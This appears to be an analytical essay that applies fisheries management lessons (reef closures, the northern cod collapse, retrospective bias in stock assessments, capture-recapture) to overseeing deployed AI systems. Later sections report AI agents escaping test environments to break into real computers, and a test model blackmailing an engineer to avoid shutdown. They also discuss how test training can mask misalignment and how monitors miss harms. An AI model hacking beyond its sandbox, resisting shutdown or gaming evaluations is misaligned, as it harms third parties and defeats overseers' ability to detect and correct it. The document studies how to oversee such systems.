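In 2004 Australia closed a further 28.4% of the 348,000 square kilometres of the Great Barrier Reef region to all fishing. McCook, Ayling and colleagues (2010) report in *Adaptive management of the Great Barrier Reef* that the biomass of coral trout, the main target of line fishing there, doubled within two years on some newly closed reefs. On most of the inshore reefs with surveys from before the closure, the difference between closed and open reefs arose because fish increased on the closed reefs, with little decline on the open ones.

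Managers could benefit from an older set of closures without understanding how it worked. In the middle of the continental shelf, outbreaks of crown-of-thorns starfish, which eat coral, were 3.75 times as frequent on fished reefs as on closed ones. Few reefs were closed at the time, and McCook and colleagues could not say why fishing would affect starfish outbreaks.

The closed reefs have also served as a comparison group. When a severe cyclone hit, coral cover and total fish density fell by similar amounts on closed and fished reefs. But Emslie, Logan and colleagues (2015), in *Expectations and outcomes of reserve network performance*, found that the biomass of coral trout fell only on the fished reefs. Without closed reefs to compare, scientists might have blamed the storm alone for that loss. *Fish predators control outbreaks of Crown-of-Thorns Starfish* makes a similar comparison, using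 surveys of 56 paired fished and unfished reefs every two years from 2006 to 2020. The six groups of fish studied had 1.4 to 2.1 times as much biomass on the unfished reefs.

Poaching weakens both uses. Grey reef sharks were about eight times as abundant on central reefs that nobody may enter as on fished reefs. Reefs that people may enter but not fish had intermediate numbers, and McCook and colleagues suspect illegal fishing is the reason. *Detecting conservation benefits of marine reserves on remote reefs* found no difference between no-entry and no-fishing reefs, but its results also suggest that poaching may be common.

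### Lost catch and displaced boats

These gains came with a fall in the fleet's catch. Advisers had told the government to expect a fall of about 10%, with recovery starting after three years. Fletcher, Kearney and Nash (2015), in *Large-scale expansion of no-take closures within the Great Barrier Reef*, compared the region with neighbouring waters where the rules had not changed in this way, and put the fall at 35%. Yearly catches dropped from 12,780 tonnes to 8,143 and showed no sign of recovery nine years later. Fletcher and colleagues conclude that where a fishery is already well managed, closing a share of the grounds reduces the catch by roughly the same share. Other rules changed at the same time, and the government paid some fishing businesses to leave, so the closures may not account for all of the fall.

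A later result seems to contradict this, but both findings can be true. In *Marine reserves contribute half of the larval supply*, Bode, Choukroun and colleagues (2025) combined fish surveys, catch records and a simulation of how currents carry larvae. Reserves cover 30% of the coral trout's reef habitat, yet 47% of the commercial catch (plausible range 37–54%) began as eggs laid there. But the reserves would have produced some young even if boats had fished them, and Bode and colleagues say their figure does not show how much the fleet would catch without reserves. Taken together, the two findings make reserves a form of insurance: the fleet gives up catch every year, and if the open reefs fail, large breeding fish survive in the reserves.

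Closing one area also sends boats to others. If managers close 30% of the grounds and leave the quota unchanged, fishing pressure on the rest rises by about 43%. *When can marine reserves improve fisheries management?* (Hilborn, Stokes and colleagues, 2004) cites a closure to protect North Sea cod that sent boats to grounds where skates and slow-growing seabed animals were more vulnerable. It also points out that fish that travel far will swim out of all but the largest reserves. On the Great Barrier Reef, Emslie and colleagues found no sign that displaced boats had reduced coral trout on the open reefs, though the study of remote reefs found smaller stocks in fished waters near the larger reserves, where boats may have been gathering at the boundary.

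Marc Mangel co-wrote both the 1998 case for reserves and this critique, whose other authors include Carl Walters and Keith Sainsbury. The disagreement is mostly about where reserves work. Hilborn and colleagues recommend them for fish that stay put, for fleets that catch many species at once, and as unfished control sites, particularly in new fisheries where nobody yet knows how much can safely be caught.

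### Rules that need no stock estimate

Rainer Froese and Daniel Pauly went further after a 2024 study found that assessments had often overstated the size of overfished stocks. Froese and Pauly (2024), in *Taking stock of global fisheries*, reduce sustainable fishing to five rules:

- Take less than grows back.
- Let fish grow and reproduce before catching them.
- Use gear that does little damage to the seabed and to other species.
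- Leave some areas unfished.
- Catch fewer small species, such as anchovies and krill, that other animals eat.

Only the rule about taking less than grows back depends on knowing the current size of the stock. Inspectors can enforce the other four by measuring nets and fish or by tracking boats. But none of them caps the total catch, so a large enough fleet could obey all four and still overfish. The coral trout fishery combines closed reefs, a minimum size, a closed season for spawning, and limits on catch and effort. Its stock is at about 59% of the unfished level.

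When managers still have to rely on an estimate they strongly doubt, Froese and Pauly would have them use the low end of the range instead of the middle. If the best estimate is 500 tonnes but the stock could be as small as 300, a rule that allows 20% of the stock to be caught gives a quota of 60 tonnes instead of 100. This puts a number on precaution, but only if the range reflects how uncertain the estimate really is.

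### Margins for deployed AI

For AI, the equivalent of a closed area is a limit that stays the same whatever the measured risk. Suppose an AI agent pays invoices for 500 companies, and each company's bank refuses to let it pay out more than €1,000 a day. If a flaw makes the agent misdirect every payment on the same day, the companies lose at most €500,000 that day, whether the developer believed the error rate was one in a thousand or one in a million. The bank has to enforce the cap because an agent that can raise its own limit could exceed it, much as a boat could fish an unguarded reserve at night.

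Withdrawal rules triggered by incidents don't need an estimate either, only staff who notice the incidents. Suppose a system handles a million sessions a week, its developer expects one serious incident in 100 million sessions, and the rule is to suspend the system after the first. If the developer is right, a suspension happens about once every two years. If the true rate is 100 times higher, the system is suspended within a week 63% of the time and within three weeks 95% of the time. The rule still lets one incident happen, so it suits harms that people can survive once. The developer should also decide in advance what would justify switching the system back on. Under the Fish Stocks Agreement, countries are similarly meant to agree on their response before a stock crosses a reference point.

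The ratchet that Ludwig and colleagues described could defeat such a rule. Imagine an insurer whose 50 clerks settle 1,000 claims a day. It gives the work to an AI system and dismisses them all. When the system starts making mistakes, switching it off means settling no claims at all, and the managers will find reasons to keep it running. Suppose instead that the insurer keeps ten clerks, who can settle 200 claims a day. If a fifth of claims are urgent, it can switch the system off and still pay the people who cannot wait. Giving those clerks 200 randomly chosen claims every day would provide the regular practice they need and show how the AI system's decisions compare with theirs.

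A developer can also keep some users on the old version of a system. Suppose it updates everyone except a random 5% of client organisations. Before the update, both groups have 10 harms per 100,000 sessions. A month later, the updated group has 25 and the unchanged group has 18. Something outside the update, such as a new kind of attack, probably accounts for 8 of the 15 extra harms, and the update for the other 7. Like the closed reefs after the cyclone, the unchanged group helps separate harm caused by the update from harm that would have happened anyway. However, those organisations go without improvements, and the developer would still have to give them urgent security fixes, which makes the comparison less clean.

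A developer who withholds a permission learns little about how the system would use it. As a compromise based on the rule for new fisheries, the developer could grant the permission to a few users, monitor them more closely than usual and widen access gradually.

### The European Commission's powers

The EU's AI Act gives a regulator some of these tools. It presumes that a general-purpose AI system poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and it imposes extra duties on the developer. The developer can contest this, but has the burden of showing that its system is an exception. Regulators can apply the threshold before anyone has measured a harm.

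Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has also been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose AI. It can demand documents, evaluate a system itself, and require a developer to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the system. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*. Developers do not need the Commission's permission to release a system, so in practice the Commission has to find a problem and make its case after release. The Act also does not set a measured level of harm that automatically triggers withdrawal, as a limit reference point would.

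The first large test concerns AI agents that got out of test environments and hacked other companies. Constantin (2026) reported in October, in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, that the EU's AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, and that lawyers disputed whether the Act covers such cases, since it exempts some research. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that in early December the Commission was still assessing the companies' answers and could open formal proceedings that month. If the lawyers who doubt that the Act applies are right, the Commission could take a system off the market but could do little about an accident that happens while its developer is still testing it.

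## Can overseers tell when their own picture is wrong?

The Commission can act against an AI system only after it has found a problem, and many developers' own rules work the same way. Both depend on evidence that shows the problem in time. Canada had plenty of evidence about northern cod, a stock off southern Labrador and north-eastern Newfoundland that once supported the world's largest cod fishery. Scientists surveyed it every year, kept detailed catch records and regularly revised their assessment. In July 1992 the government closed the fishery because so few adult fish were left.

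### The northern cod collapse

Foreign trawlers had depleted many stocks off the Canadian coast by the early 1970s, and in 1977 Canada took control of fishing out to 200 miles. *Learning from History* (1996), by the Fisheries Resource Conservation Council (FRCC), which advised Canada's fisheries minister, describes what followed on the Atlantic coast. Managers aimed to take about 20% of the commercial stock each year. With the foreign boats gone, stocks grew, catch rates rose quickly, and critics accused the scientists of underestimating the stocks. Owners bought more powerful boats despite repeated warnings that the 1977 fleet could already catch all the rebuilt stocks would yield.

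Evidence about northern cod began to conflict in the 1980s. Offshore trawlers reported high catch rates, while the government's research survey showed much less growth in the stock. Inshore fishers, who set traps and nets near the coast, said cod were becoming scarcer and smaller. Officials gave these warnings little weight, partly because inshore catches also depend on whether the water is warm enough to bring cod to the coast.

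In 1989 government scientists concluded that the stock was much smaller than they had believed. Meeting the 20% target would have meant cutting the quota from 266,000 tonnes to 125,000, but the minister set it at 235,000.

When the estimate of a stock's size is too high, a fleet can take far more than 20% of the stock without breaking any rule. Something like this happened along the whole coast. According to the FRCC, before the closures fishing was killing cod and similar fish at about four times the natural rate, which works out to roughly half of the commercial-sized fish each year.

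Myers and Cadigan (1994) report in *Was an increase in natural mortality responsible for the collapse* that the estimated weight of spawning cod fell from 1.6 million tonnes in 1962 to 22,000 in 1992. The immediate reason Canada closed the fishery was that the estimate of the fish available to the fleet dropped by 500,000 tonnes between 1991 and 1992. Canada announced a two-year moratorium, but it lasted until 2024. The government now rates the stock as healthy, a label that Oceana Canada's *Improved Northern Cod Outlook Doesn't Mean Recovery* (2026) criticises.

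### Why a catch rate can stay high

Many accounts of the collapse blame the trawlers' catch rates, which can stay high while a stock shrinks because the boats follow the remaining fish. One simple way to describe this is to let the catch rate *U* vary with the square root of the biomass *B*:

*U = q√B*

Here *q* is a constant that reflects how well the boats find and catch fish. If the stock falls by 75%, a quarter of it is left. The square root of a quarter is a half, so the catch rate falls by only 50%. A manager who assumes the rate is proportional to the stock will believe half the fish remain.

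| Stock left (% of the original) | Catch rate (% of the original) | How far the manager overestimates the stock |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 80 | 1.25 times |
| 25 | 50 | 2 times |
| 10 | 32 | 3.2 times |

The overestimate grows as the stock shrinks, so it is largest when the stock is in most danger. Better equipment makes the overestimate worse. If new nets and sonar raise each boat's catch rate by 4% a year, they double it in about 18 years, which cancels out the 50% fall. The catch rate would then be unchanged even though the stock had lost three quarters of its fish.

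The usual lesson from the cod is that managers should always pay for surveys and not treat catch rates as a measure of the stock. People have drawn other lessons too. Optimistic long-term forecasts encourage owners to build too many boats. Overfishing can leave too few spawners even in a species that lays millions of eggs, so target catches should be lower than managers once thought, especially when the stock estimate is uncertain. If accurate assessments cost too much, closing large areas may protect the stock better.

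*Did over-reliance on commercial catch rate data precipitate the collapse*, a 2005 study, tested the claim about catch rates by comparing stock estimates based on both surveys and catch rates with estimates based on the survey alone. It also tried other formulas linking catch rate to stock size. Using catch rates did inflate the estimate in some years, but the study found no evidence that the assumed link between catch rate and stock size was a significant factor in the collapse.

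Catch rates also had some value. In an analysis cited by Myers and Cadigan, Jeffrey Hutchings and Ransom Myers used trawl and gill-net catch rates to argue that the decline had been gradual and that fishing alone could have caused it. The rates may have done more harm outside the assessment. The FRCC reports that they encouraged the optimism that led owners to invest. Changing a formula in the scientists' model would not have prevented that investment.

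### Errors that move together

Scientists also put too much trust in the survey. Each autumn they used a research vessel to estimate how many cod there were at each age, and the assessment used the estimates for ages 3 to 12. The standard method assumed that the errors in these ten estimates were independent, meaning that an overestimate at one age would not make an overestimate at another more likely.

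Myers and Cadigan found that in most of the surveys they examined, when scientists overestimated the number of three-year-olds in a given year, they usually overestimated the four-year-olds as well. Changes in the sea or in how the crew handled the net may have made it catch more fish of every age.

Correlated errors greatly reduce what scientists can learn from a survey. The average of ten independent errors is typically about 32% as large as a single error, but if the errors within a year have a correlation of 0.8, the average is about 91% as large. Ten age groups then provide little more information than one, and a scientist who assumes the errors are independent will report an error range about a third as wide as it should be.

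The mistake affected how scientists explained the collapse. After 1991 the survey found far fewer cod than the assessment had predicted, and some scientists suggested that an unusually cold winter had killed many fish. When Myers and Cadigan assumed independent errors, the statistics supported this idea. But the same calculation implied that the 1991 stock was the largest in the analysis, three times its size in the mid-1980s. They called this result "completely unrealistic".

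The evidence for a sudden die-off was no longer statistically significant in an analysis that allowed for correlated errors. Estimates of the recent stock fell, and the decline appeared to have begun around 1985. Fishing had been heavy enough to cause the collapse even without extra natural deaths. Winters like that of 1991 had also been common between 1800 and 1950, when fleets took 200,000 tonnes a year without destroying the stock.

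With the 1993 data added, the calculation showed more natural deaths from 1991 onwards, but Myers and Cadigan distrusted the result. The 1993 catch records were poor, and the model's errors were still mostly in one direction before about 1987 and in the other afterwards, which suggested that some other assumption was wrong.

When a forecast fails, overseers have to decide whether the world has changed or they were wrong all along. A sudden die-off was a plausible explanation, but it would also have meant that earlier quotas had been reasonable. An AI developer whose monitor suddenly finds more harm faces the same choice, and may blame a new group of attackers when the monitor had been missing similar harm for months. Rechecking old conversations would help show which is true.

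### Comparing old assessments with new ones

Fisheries scientists can check their past estimates because a new assessment also re-estimates the stock in earlier years. A consistent gap between the original and later estimates for the same years is called retrospective bias.

Edgar, Bates and colleagues (2024), in *Stock assessment models overstate sustainability of the world's fisheries*, compared 756 older estimates of the size of 230 fish stocks with the latest estimates for the same years. They measured each stock as a share of its largest recorded size. The older estimates were 11.5% higher on average, and scientists had overestimated 66% of the stocks. In 17% of cases the older figure was more than 1.5 times the latest one, and in 8.5% it was more than double.

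The size and direction of the error depended on the state of the stock. According to the researchers' statistical model, 14 years of hindsight halved the estimates for collapsed stocks (those below 10% of their largest size) and raised the estimates for healthy stocks by 23%. The scientists who assessed these stocks had therefore tended to underestimate both how far the collapsed stocks had fallen and how well the healthy ones were doing.

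The errors were largest for the year of the assessment, which can create what Edgar and colleagues call a phantom recovery. Suppose a depleted stock stays at 200 tonnes. Each assessment gets the past years right but puts the current year at 300. Managers see a rise from 200 to 300 and may allow a larger catch. Three years later, a new assessment corrects the old figure to 200 and again puts the current year at 300, so the stock seems to be recovering again. Under a rule that allows a catch of 20%, the fleet takes 60 tonnes a year instead of 40, which may be enough to keep the stock from recovering. *Fisheries Research Overestimates Fish Stocks* (2024), from the German ocean research centre GEOMAR, gives North Sea sole as an example, with phantom recoveries in 2018 and 2021.

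Edgar and colleagues then asked how many stocks would look worse if today's assessments had the same errors as past ones. The number classed as collapsed rose from 13 to 24. The 11 additional collapses are only projections, but they could still change a manager's decision, because a stock classed as collapsed usually gets much stricter limits.

### Is the latest assessment closest to the truth?

All of these comparisons assume that the latest assessment is the most accurate. Edgar and colleagues argue that it should be, on average, because scientists have more years of data and know more about how to build the model. But Steven Cadrin, who has worked on stock assessments for decades, calls the findings "invalid", partly because recent assessments may be just as prone to error as old ones (*Counting all the fish in the sea may be even trickier*, West Hawaii Today, 2024, reprinted from the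 New York Times).

Recent revisions give him some support. In 2025 the International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES), which advises European governments, re-examined north-east Atlantic mackerel and raised its estimate of the stock. FiskerForum, a fishing news site, quotes ICES as saying that the increase came mostly from a new assumption about natural deaths. Nobody observes the natural death rate directly. Changing the assumed rate altered the estimated history of the stock over more than a decade, and another change could reverse the revision.

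Even very good data do not prevent large revisions to stock assessments. In *Ray Hilborn presentation*, Hilborn (2024) told the council that manages fisheries off the US west coast that Pacific halibut has perhaps the best data in the world. He said its scientists had still found, twice in 35 years, that their assessments were wrong by perhaps a factor of two. He was speaking in a dispute over strict limits for another species, on behalf of a sport fishing group with an interest in the outcome.

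Part of the contrast between healthy and depleted stocks could also come from sorting them by their latest assessment. Suppose every stock is at 40% of its largest size, and each assessment is equally likely to put it at 30% or 50%, regardless of what earlier ones found. Stocks labeled overfished because their latest reading is 30% will have older readings that average 40%, a third higher. Stocks whose latest reading is 50% will also have older readings that average 40%, a fifth lower. This resembles the published pattern, even though none of the assessments is biased.

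Edgar and colleagues also classified stocks by their condition five years before the last assessment year, and the results changed little. That is some reassurance, although an error that lasts several years within the same assessment would affect both classifications. Sorting cannot explain the overall figure of 11.5%, because that is an average across all 230 stocks. To dismiss that figure, a critic would have to explain why recent assessments are usually too low, because random errors would not produce it.

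Managers can use the revisions to judge how uncertain assessments are without deciding which one is right. Successive estimates for the same year differed by an average factor of 1.4, and when two estimates differ by that much, at least one must be wrong by about 17% or more. Edgar and colleagues report that these differences were much larger than the error ranges given with individual assessments. Those ranges left out most of the uncertainty from the choice of assumptions.

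Some managers already correct for this. If the last five assessments averaged 25% too high, they can divide the next estimate by 1.25, reducing 1,000 tonnes to 800. Hilborn says that many managers use past errors in this way, and that much of what Edgar and colleagues recommend is already in place. The correction works only while new errors resemble old ones. Pew's *Bias in Fisheries Models Could Be Driving Overfishing* reports that Edgar has also proposed a "red team" to look for the worst plausible scenario. It acknowledges that scientists disagree about how common the bias is.

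### Revised judgements about AI

AI developers have also had to correct past judgements. In August 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risks of its systems between February and July. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the report's security sections, the company went back and raised its rating for the risk involving known chemical and biological weapons after discovering an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the automatic filters that look for dangerous requests. The revised rating was still no worse than "low", but the company had relied for most of a year on a safeguard that did not work as it believed.

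Anthropic found another mistake partly by chance. In July it searched about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests and reported three cases in which its Claude systems had broken into real computers outside the test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search had missed some records in which Claude also had internet access. Staff noticed this in August while preparing files for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities, and the missing records included a fourth break-in. The company then searched about 481 million records and found no other cases as serious.

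*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, assessed another of the company's judgements. Anthropic had rated as low the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, which means an AI system pursuing aims its developers did not intend. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its systems were not yet capable enough to cause such harm. They called the company's evidence "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

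The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have vetoed their review, though it removed nothing. Their conclusion was more useful than the rating, because a risk that is low because a model lacks ability can rise with the next release. Cod once had similar protection. The FRCC notes that boats could not fish in some places, seasons and weather, which gave the fish a refuge until better technology removed it.

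METR had access to much more unpublished data when it reviewed another part of the report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from AI systems doing AI research was low in mid-July, but METR thought it plausible that the systems had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. In a fishery, this would be like learning from a later assessment that a stock had already passed its reference point when managers set the quota.

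Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists several ways the company could be mistaken. Its systems might be better at acting covertly or recognise tests more often than it believes, and their abilities might change suddenly as they grow. The report also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment, which may catch errors in reasoning but is not an independent check on whether Claude can be trusted.

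A developer could measure its own retrospective bias by storing each month's estimate and later re-estimating the same month. Suppose it estimated 10 harms per 100,000 sessions in March, then rechecked the same sessions in September with a better grader and found 14. If April and May show similar gaps, the developer should expect its September estimate to be too low as well, and should multiply it by about 1.4 until it has a better one. This requires keeping a sample of old conversations, which may conflict with promises to delete users' data.

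### When the test score improves and the system does not

Developers can also break the link between an indicator and what it measures. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied a test in which an AI system faces an invented dilemma and can reach its goal by acting badly, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. An older system, Claude Sonnet 4, misbehaved in 22% of cases. The researchers trained it on thousands of similar scenarios in which the AI system behaved well.

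The first attempt reduced the rate of misbehaviour only to 15%. Adding good reasons for behaving well to the training examples lowered it to about 3%, and more data lowered it to about 1%. But training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits of other situations. The test score had become misleading, like a catch rate that stays high while the stock declines. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on cases like the test makes misalignment harder to detect without doing much to reduce it.

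The researchers then trained the system on examples that looked quite different from the test, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI system gives thoughtful advice. They achieved the same improvement on the test with one twenty-eighth as much data, and the system also did better in a broader audit. The lesson for overseers is to keep some checks out of training. If the score on the familiar test improves but the separate check does not, the familiar test has probably stopped being a good measure.

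In *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco (2026) argue that every test developers optimise for will stop tracking what it is supposed to measure. They criticise adaptive governance for assuming that its sources of information remain reliable enough to guide adjustments. They want independent reviewers to check each measure regularly, and they want a measure to expire unless someone shows that it still works. Warning signs include scores that suddenly reach the maximum, and test results that improve while results in real use do not.

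Adaptive managers could accept much of this, since checking the instruments is a form of learning, but finding something to check them against is harder. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that no settled methods exist for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control. A fisheries scientist who doubts the catch rate can send out a research vessel, but overseers of AI have no equivalent survey for this risk.

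### Estimating what nobody found

Overseers can use capture-recapture, a technique from wildlife research, to estimate how many harms they have missed, as long as the harms are of a kind they can recognise. The reasoning is the same as in tagging fish or planting invented test cases, but the incidents found by one check take the place of the tagged fish, so every case is real.

Suppose a monitor finds 60 incidents in a month, and a separate team of reviewers finds 50 in the same period. Thirty incidents appear on both lists. The reviewers therefore found 30 of the monitor's 60, or half. If they found half of all the incidents, there were 50 ÷ 0.5 = 100. In general, for two checks that find *n₁* and *n₂* incidents with *m* in common, the estimated total is

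*N = n₁ × n₂ / m*

Together the two checks found 60 + 50 − 30 = 80 different incidents, so about 20 went unseen. With numbers this small, the total could easily be from about 85 to 115, which would mean 5 to 35 unseen. Staff also have to remove false alarms and recognise when two reports describe the same incident. If they miss some matches, *m* will be too small and the estimate too high.

The calculation depends on the checks being independent. Suppose there are 200 incidents, 90 obvious and 110 subtle. The monitor finds 56 obvious incidents and 4 subtle ones. The reviewers find 48 and 2. Even if the two checks are independent within each group, about 30 incidents will appear on both lists. The overseers get the same counts as before, 60, 50 and 30, and conclude that 20 incidents are missing when 120 are. If neither check can recognise a certain kind of harm, those incidents have no effect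 on the estimate, however many there are.

Myers and Cadigan found the same mistake in the cod surveys, where agreement among ten age groups looked like strong evidence because scientists ignored the errors the groups shared. Two AI graders built from the same system are likely to share errors too. Specialised checks cause the opposite problem. If the monitor is better at finding fraud and the reviewers are better at finding medical errors, their lists will overlap less. With 15 incidents in common instead of 30, the estimate would double to 200, even if the real total were still 100.

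Overseers should therefore choose checks that work in different ways, such as an automatic monitor, a random human audit and complaints from users. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes a similar mix of fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and audits in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. OpenAI acknowledges that each has weaknesses.

A third check can also show whether the other two are independent. Suppose users report 40 incidents, and the monitor also found 24 of them and the reviewers 20. If the monitor and the reviewers work independently, about 24 × 20 ÷ 40 = 12 of the 40 should be on both of their lists. If 18 are, the monitor and the reviewers tend to find the same incidents, and the original estimate of 100 is probably too low. Users will not report harm they never notice, so any kind of harm that all three checks miss would still go undetected.

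Anthropic's larger search is a small test of this kind, because it found all four break-ins that the company already knew about. A search that detected half of such cases would find all four about 6% of the time, so this one probably does better than that. But a search that detected 70% would find all four about 24% of the time, and four cases are too few to rule out that rate. All four also happened in tests built by the same outside partner, after Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, so finding them is weak evidence that the search would catch a break-in that began in some other way.

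## Does the system stay the same long enough to learn from it?

Checking one estimate against another takes months or years, and what overseers are estimating may change in the meantime. The simplest fisheries methods assume that a stock has a fixed productivity that scientists can learn with enough data. Statisticians call a system non-stationary when its underlying rates change over time. Evidence from such a system goes out of date, so managers need to know how long their evidence will stay useful as well as how much they have.

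### How often fish productivity shifts

Vert-pre, Amoroso and colleagues (2013), in *Frequency and intensity of productivity regime shifts in marine fish stocks*, used the records of 230 stocks to calculate each stock's surplus production for each year. Surplus production is the change in a stock's biomass plus the catch. If a stock grows from 500 to 520 tonnes while the fleet catches 80, its surplus production is 100 tonnes.

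They then asked which of four explanations best fitted each stock. They checked their method on simulated stocks where they knew the right answer, and used its mistakes to correct the results.

| What surplus production depends on | Stocks it fits best | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Stock size alone | 18.3% | 24% |
| Periods of high and low productivity, whatever the stock size | 38.6% | 27% |
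| Stock size, but the relationship shifts from time to time | 30.5% | 45% |
| Neither (production varies at random) | 12.6% | 4% |

The best explanation for about 70% of stocks includes shifts in productivity, with or without the correction. Stock size matters for a similar share after the correction, so a curve like Schaefer's still describes a real relationship, but that relationship changes over time. Vert-pre and colleagues counted 314 shifts in 160 stocks, and increases were about as common as declines.

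The distinction affects what managers gain by rebuilding a stock. If production depends on stock size, cutting the catch now leads to larger catches later. If production depends mostly on outside conditions, the same cut leaves more fish in the sea but may not increase later catches.

The method falsely reported shifts in 22% of simulated stocks that depended on size alone. Pélissié, Devictor and colleagues (2026), in *Abrupt declines in fish productivity often precede stock collapses in marine fisheries*, applied a stricter test to 315 stocks. They counted a shift only if two independent methods found one within five years of each other, and they allowed at most one per stock. They found abrupt shifts in 25.7% of stocks, split almost evenly between declines and increases. Without the second method, the figure was 51.4%. *Extended fisheries recovery timelines in a changing environment* used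 a looser definition, counting any significant departure from a fixed Schaefer-type curve, and found one in 68% of stocks. How often shifts occur therefore depends heavily on how large and sudden a change must be to count.

Abrupt declines were more common where the sea had warmed faster, although the variables in the study explained only about a fifth of the pattern. Warming also makes stock estimates worse. Edgar and colleagues found that older assessments tended to overstate stocks in warming regions. Eleven of the 42 stocks with an abrupt decline later collapsed, and most of those declines came four to twelve years before the collapse. Pélissié and colleagues think managers could act in this period. But their method ignores any shift in the last five years of a record, because such shifts are too uncertain. A manager who relied on it would spend much of that time waiting for confirmation.

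Averages across the world's fisheries hide these changes. In *Global Marine Fishery Stock Productivity Under Climate Change*, Ma, Huse and colleagues (2026) found that temperature and chlorophyll, a measure of plankton, had significantly affected productivity in about half of the stocks they assessed. They expect global productivity to fall by only about 3% by 2100 if emissions stay high, because gains in some stocks roughly offset losses in others. Someone who manages one of the declining stocks could therefore face a larger loss than the global average.

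### Cod in the Gulf of Maine

Cod in the Gulf of Maine live near the warm edge of the species' range. The Lenfest Ocean Program's *Preventing Another New England Cod Crisis* (2015) describes research led by Andrew Pershing of the Gulf of Maine Research Institute. Between 2004 and 2013, the surface of the gulf warmed by 0.23°C a year, faster than 99.9% of the world's ocean. Pershing's team concluded that warmer water reduced spawning and the survival of young cod. The official assessment model left temperature out, so managers set quotas too high, and boats that stayed within their quotas still took more fish than the stock could replace.

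NOAA's *Warming Waters a Major Factor in Gulf of Maine Cod Collapse* reports that managers repeatedly tightened catch limits, but the cod stock still fell to 3–4% of the sustainable level. Pershing's team expected a small fishery to be possible by about 2030, with a lower target for the stock because a warmer gulf can support fewer cod.

Other scientists disputed the calculation. Palmer, Deroba and colleagues (2016), in *Comment on “Slow adaptation in the face of rapid warming”*, argued that the extra deaths Pershing's team had attributed to warming were an artefact of the method. A separate comment with the same title (2016) called the population analysis flawed. Pershing, Alexander and colleagues (2016), in *Response to Comments on “Slow adaptation in the face of rapid warming”*, defended the result. The dispute was about how much of the decline warming had caused, and none of them needed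 to deny that the gulf had warmed.

Scientists have since found that the official map of the stocks was also wrong. Conservation Law Foundation, which has sued over cod several times since 1991, recounts the history in its *Notice of Petition for Rulemaking* (2026). US managers had divided their cod into two stocks since 1977. Their scientific advisers had raised doubts about this by 2012, and a 2023 review replaced the two stocks with four. Assessments in 2024 put the western Gulf of Maine stock at 3% of its target. The regional council proposed rules for the four stocks, but NOAA rejected the proposal in 2025 on procedural grounds. According to NOAA Fisheries' *Northeast Multispecies Groundfish Amendment 25*, the four stocks have their own limits for the fishing year that began in May 2026. The correction took about 14 years from the first formal doubts, longer than the decade of warming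 that Pershing's team studied.

Forecasts for these waters become unreliable much sooner. Groundfish PDT (2025), the technical team that advises the New England council, cites evidence that stock projections are unreliable beyond two to three years. It also warns that the later years of a projection depend on young fish nobody has yet observed, which it calls "paper fish".

### Snow crab in the Bering Sea

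In the Gulf of Maine, fishing and warming both harmed the stock, and scientists still disagree about how much each contributed. The eastern Bering Sea snow crab collapsed even though its managers had an annual survey, a long research programme and a good reputation. Szuwalski, Aydin and colleagues (2023) report in *The collapse of eastern Bering Sea snow crab* that the survey found record numbers in 2018, and that scientists expected catches to rise to levels not seen in decades. The 2019 survey found that about half of the largest group of young crab on record had disappeared. The pandemic stopped the 2020 survey. The 2021 survey found the fewest crab since the survey began in 1975, and more than 10 billion had disappeared in three years.

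The crab might have moved rather than died, so the researchers checked where the crab could have gone. Surveys further north did not find enough crab of the right sizes. Catch rates in Russian waters had fallen. The deeper slope at the edge of the shelf has less than a tenth as much habitat as the shelf itself. Numbers of Tanner crab, a similar species in the same survey, had risen, which suggests the survey was still working.

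The most likely cause was a marine heatwave in 2018 and 2019. The water was not hot enough to kill the crab directly, but a snow crab needs nearly twice as much food at 3°C as at 0°C. There were also so many crab that the population's total need for food quadrupled between 2017 and 2018, reaching twice the previous record. Crab of the same size weighed about 15% less in 2018 than in 2017. Szuwalski and colleagues conclude that starvation probably played a part, and they found no strong link with trawling, disease or predators.

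They also removed the latest years of data and tried to forecast them, to test whether anyone could have predicted the collapse. The forecasts showed deaths increasing, but not by nearly enough, because the remaining data contained nothing like the conditions of 2018 and 2019.

The Bering Sea snow crab fishery had a limit of 45 million pounds in 2020 and then closed for two seasons (Saving Seafood, 2025). SeafoodSource's *Alaska Bering Sea snow crab fishery kicks off second season back* reports that it reopened with a limit of 4.7 million pounds, which managers then raised to 9.3 million. *Bering Sea crabbers buoyed by increased catch limits this season* (Reuther, 2026) reports that limits for the region's crab fisheries rose again in October 2026. Managers could respond quickly after 2021 because the annual survey resumed, though the survey could not have prevented the heatwave.

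### Ducks and a fixed set of explanations

Managers can prepare for being wrong by using several explanations at once. The US Fish and Wildlife Service has done this for duck hunting since 1995. For mallards in the middle of the continent, it started with four models that combined two views of hunting (it adds to natural deaths, or it mostly kills ducks that would have died anyway) with two views of breeding (crowding reduces it strongly, or only weakly). Each year staff compare the spring count with the four predictions and use Bayes' rule to give more weight to the models that predicted the count better.

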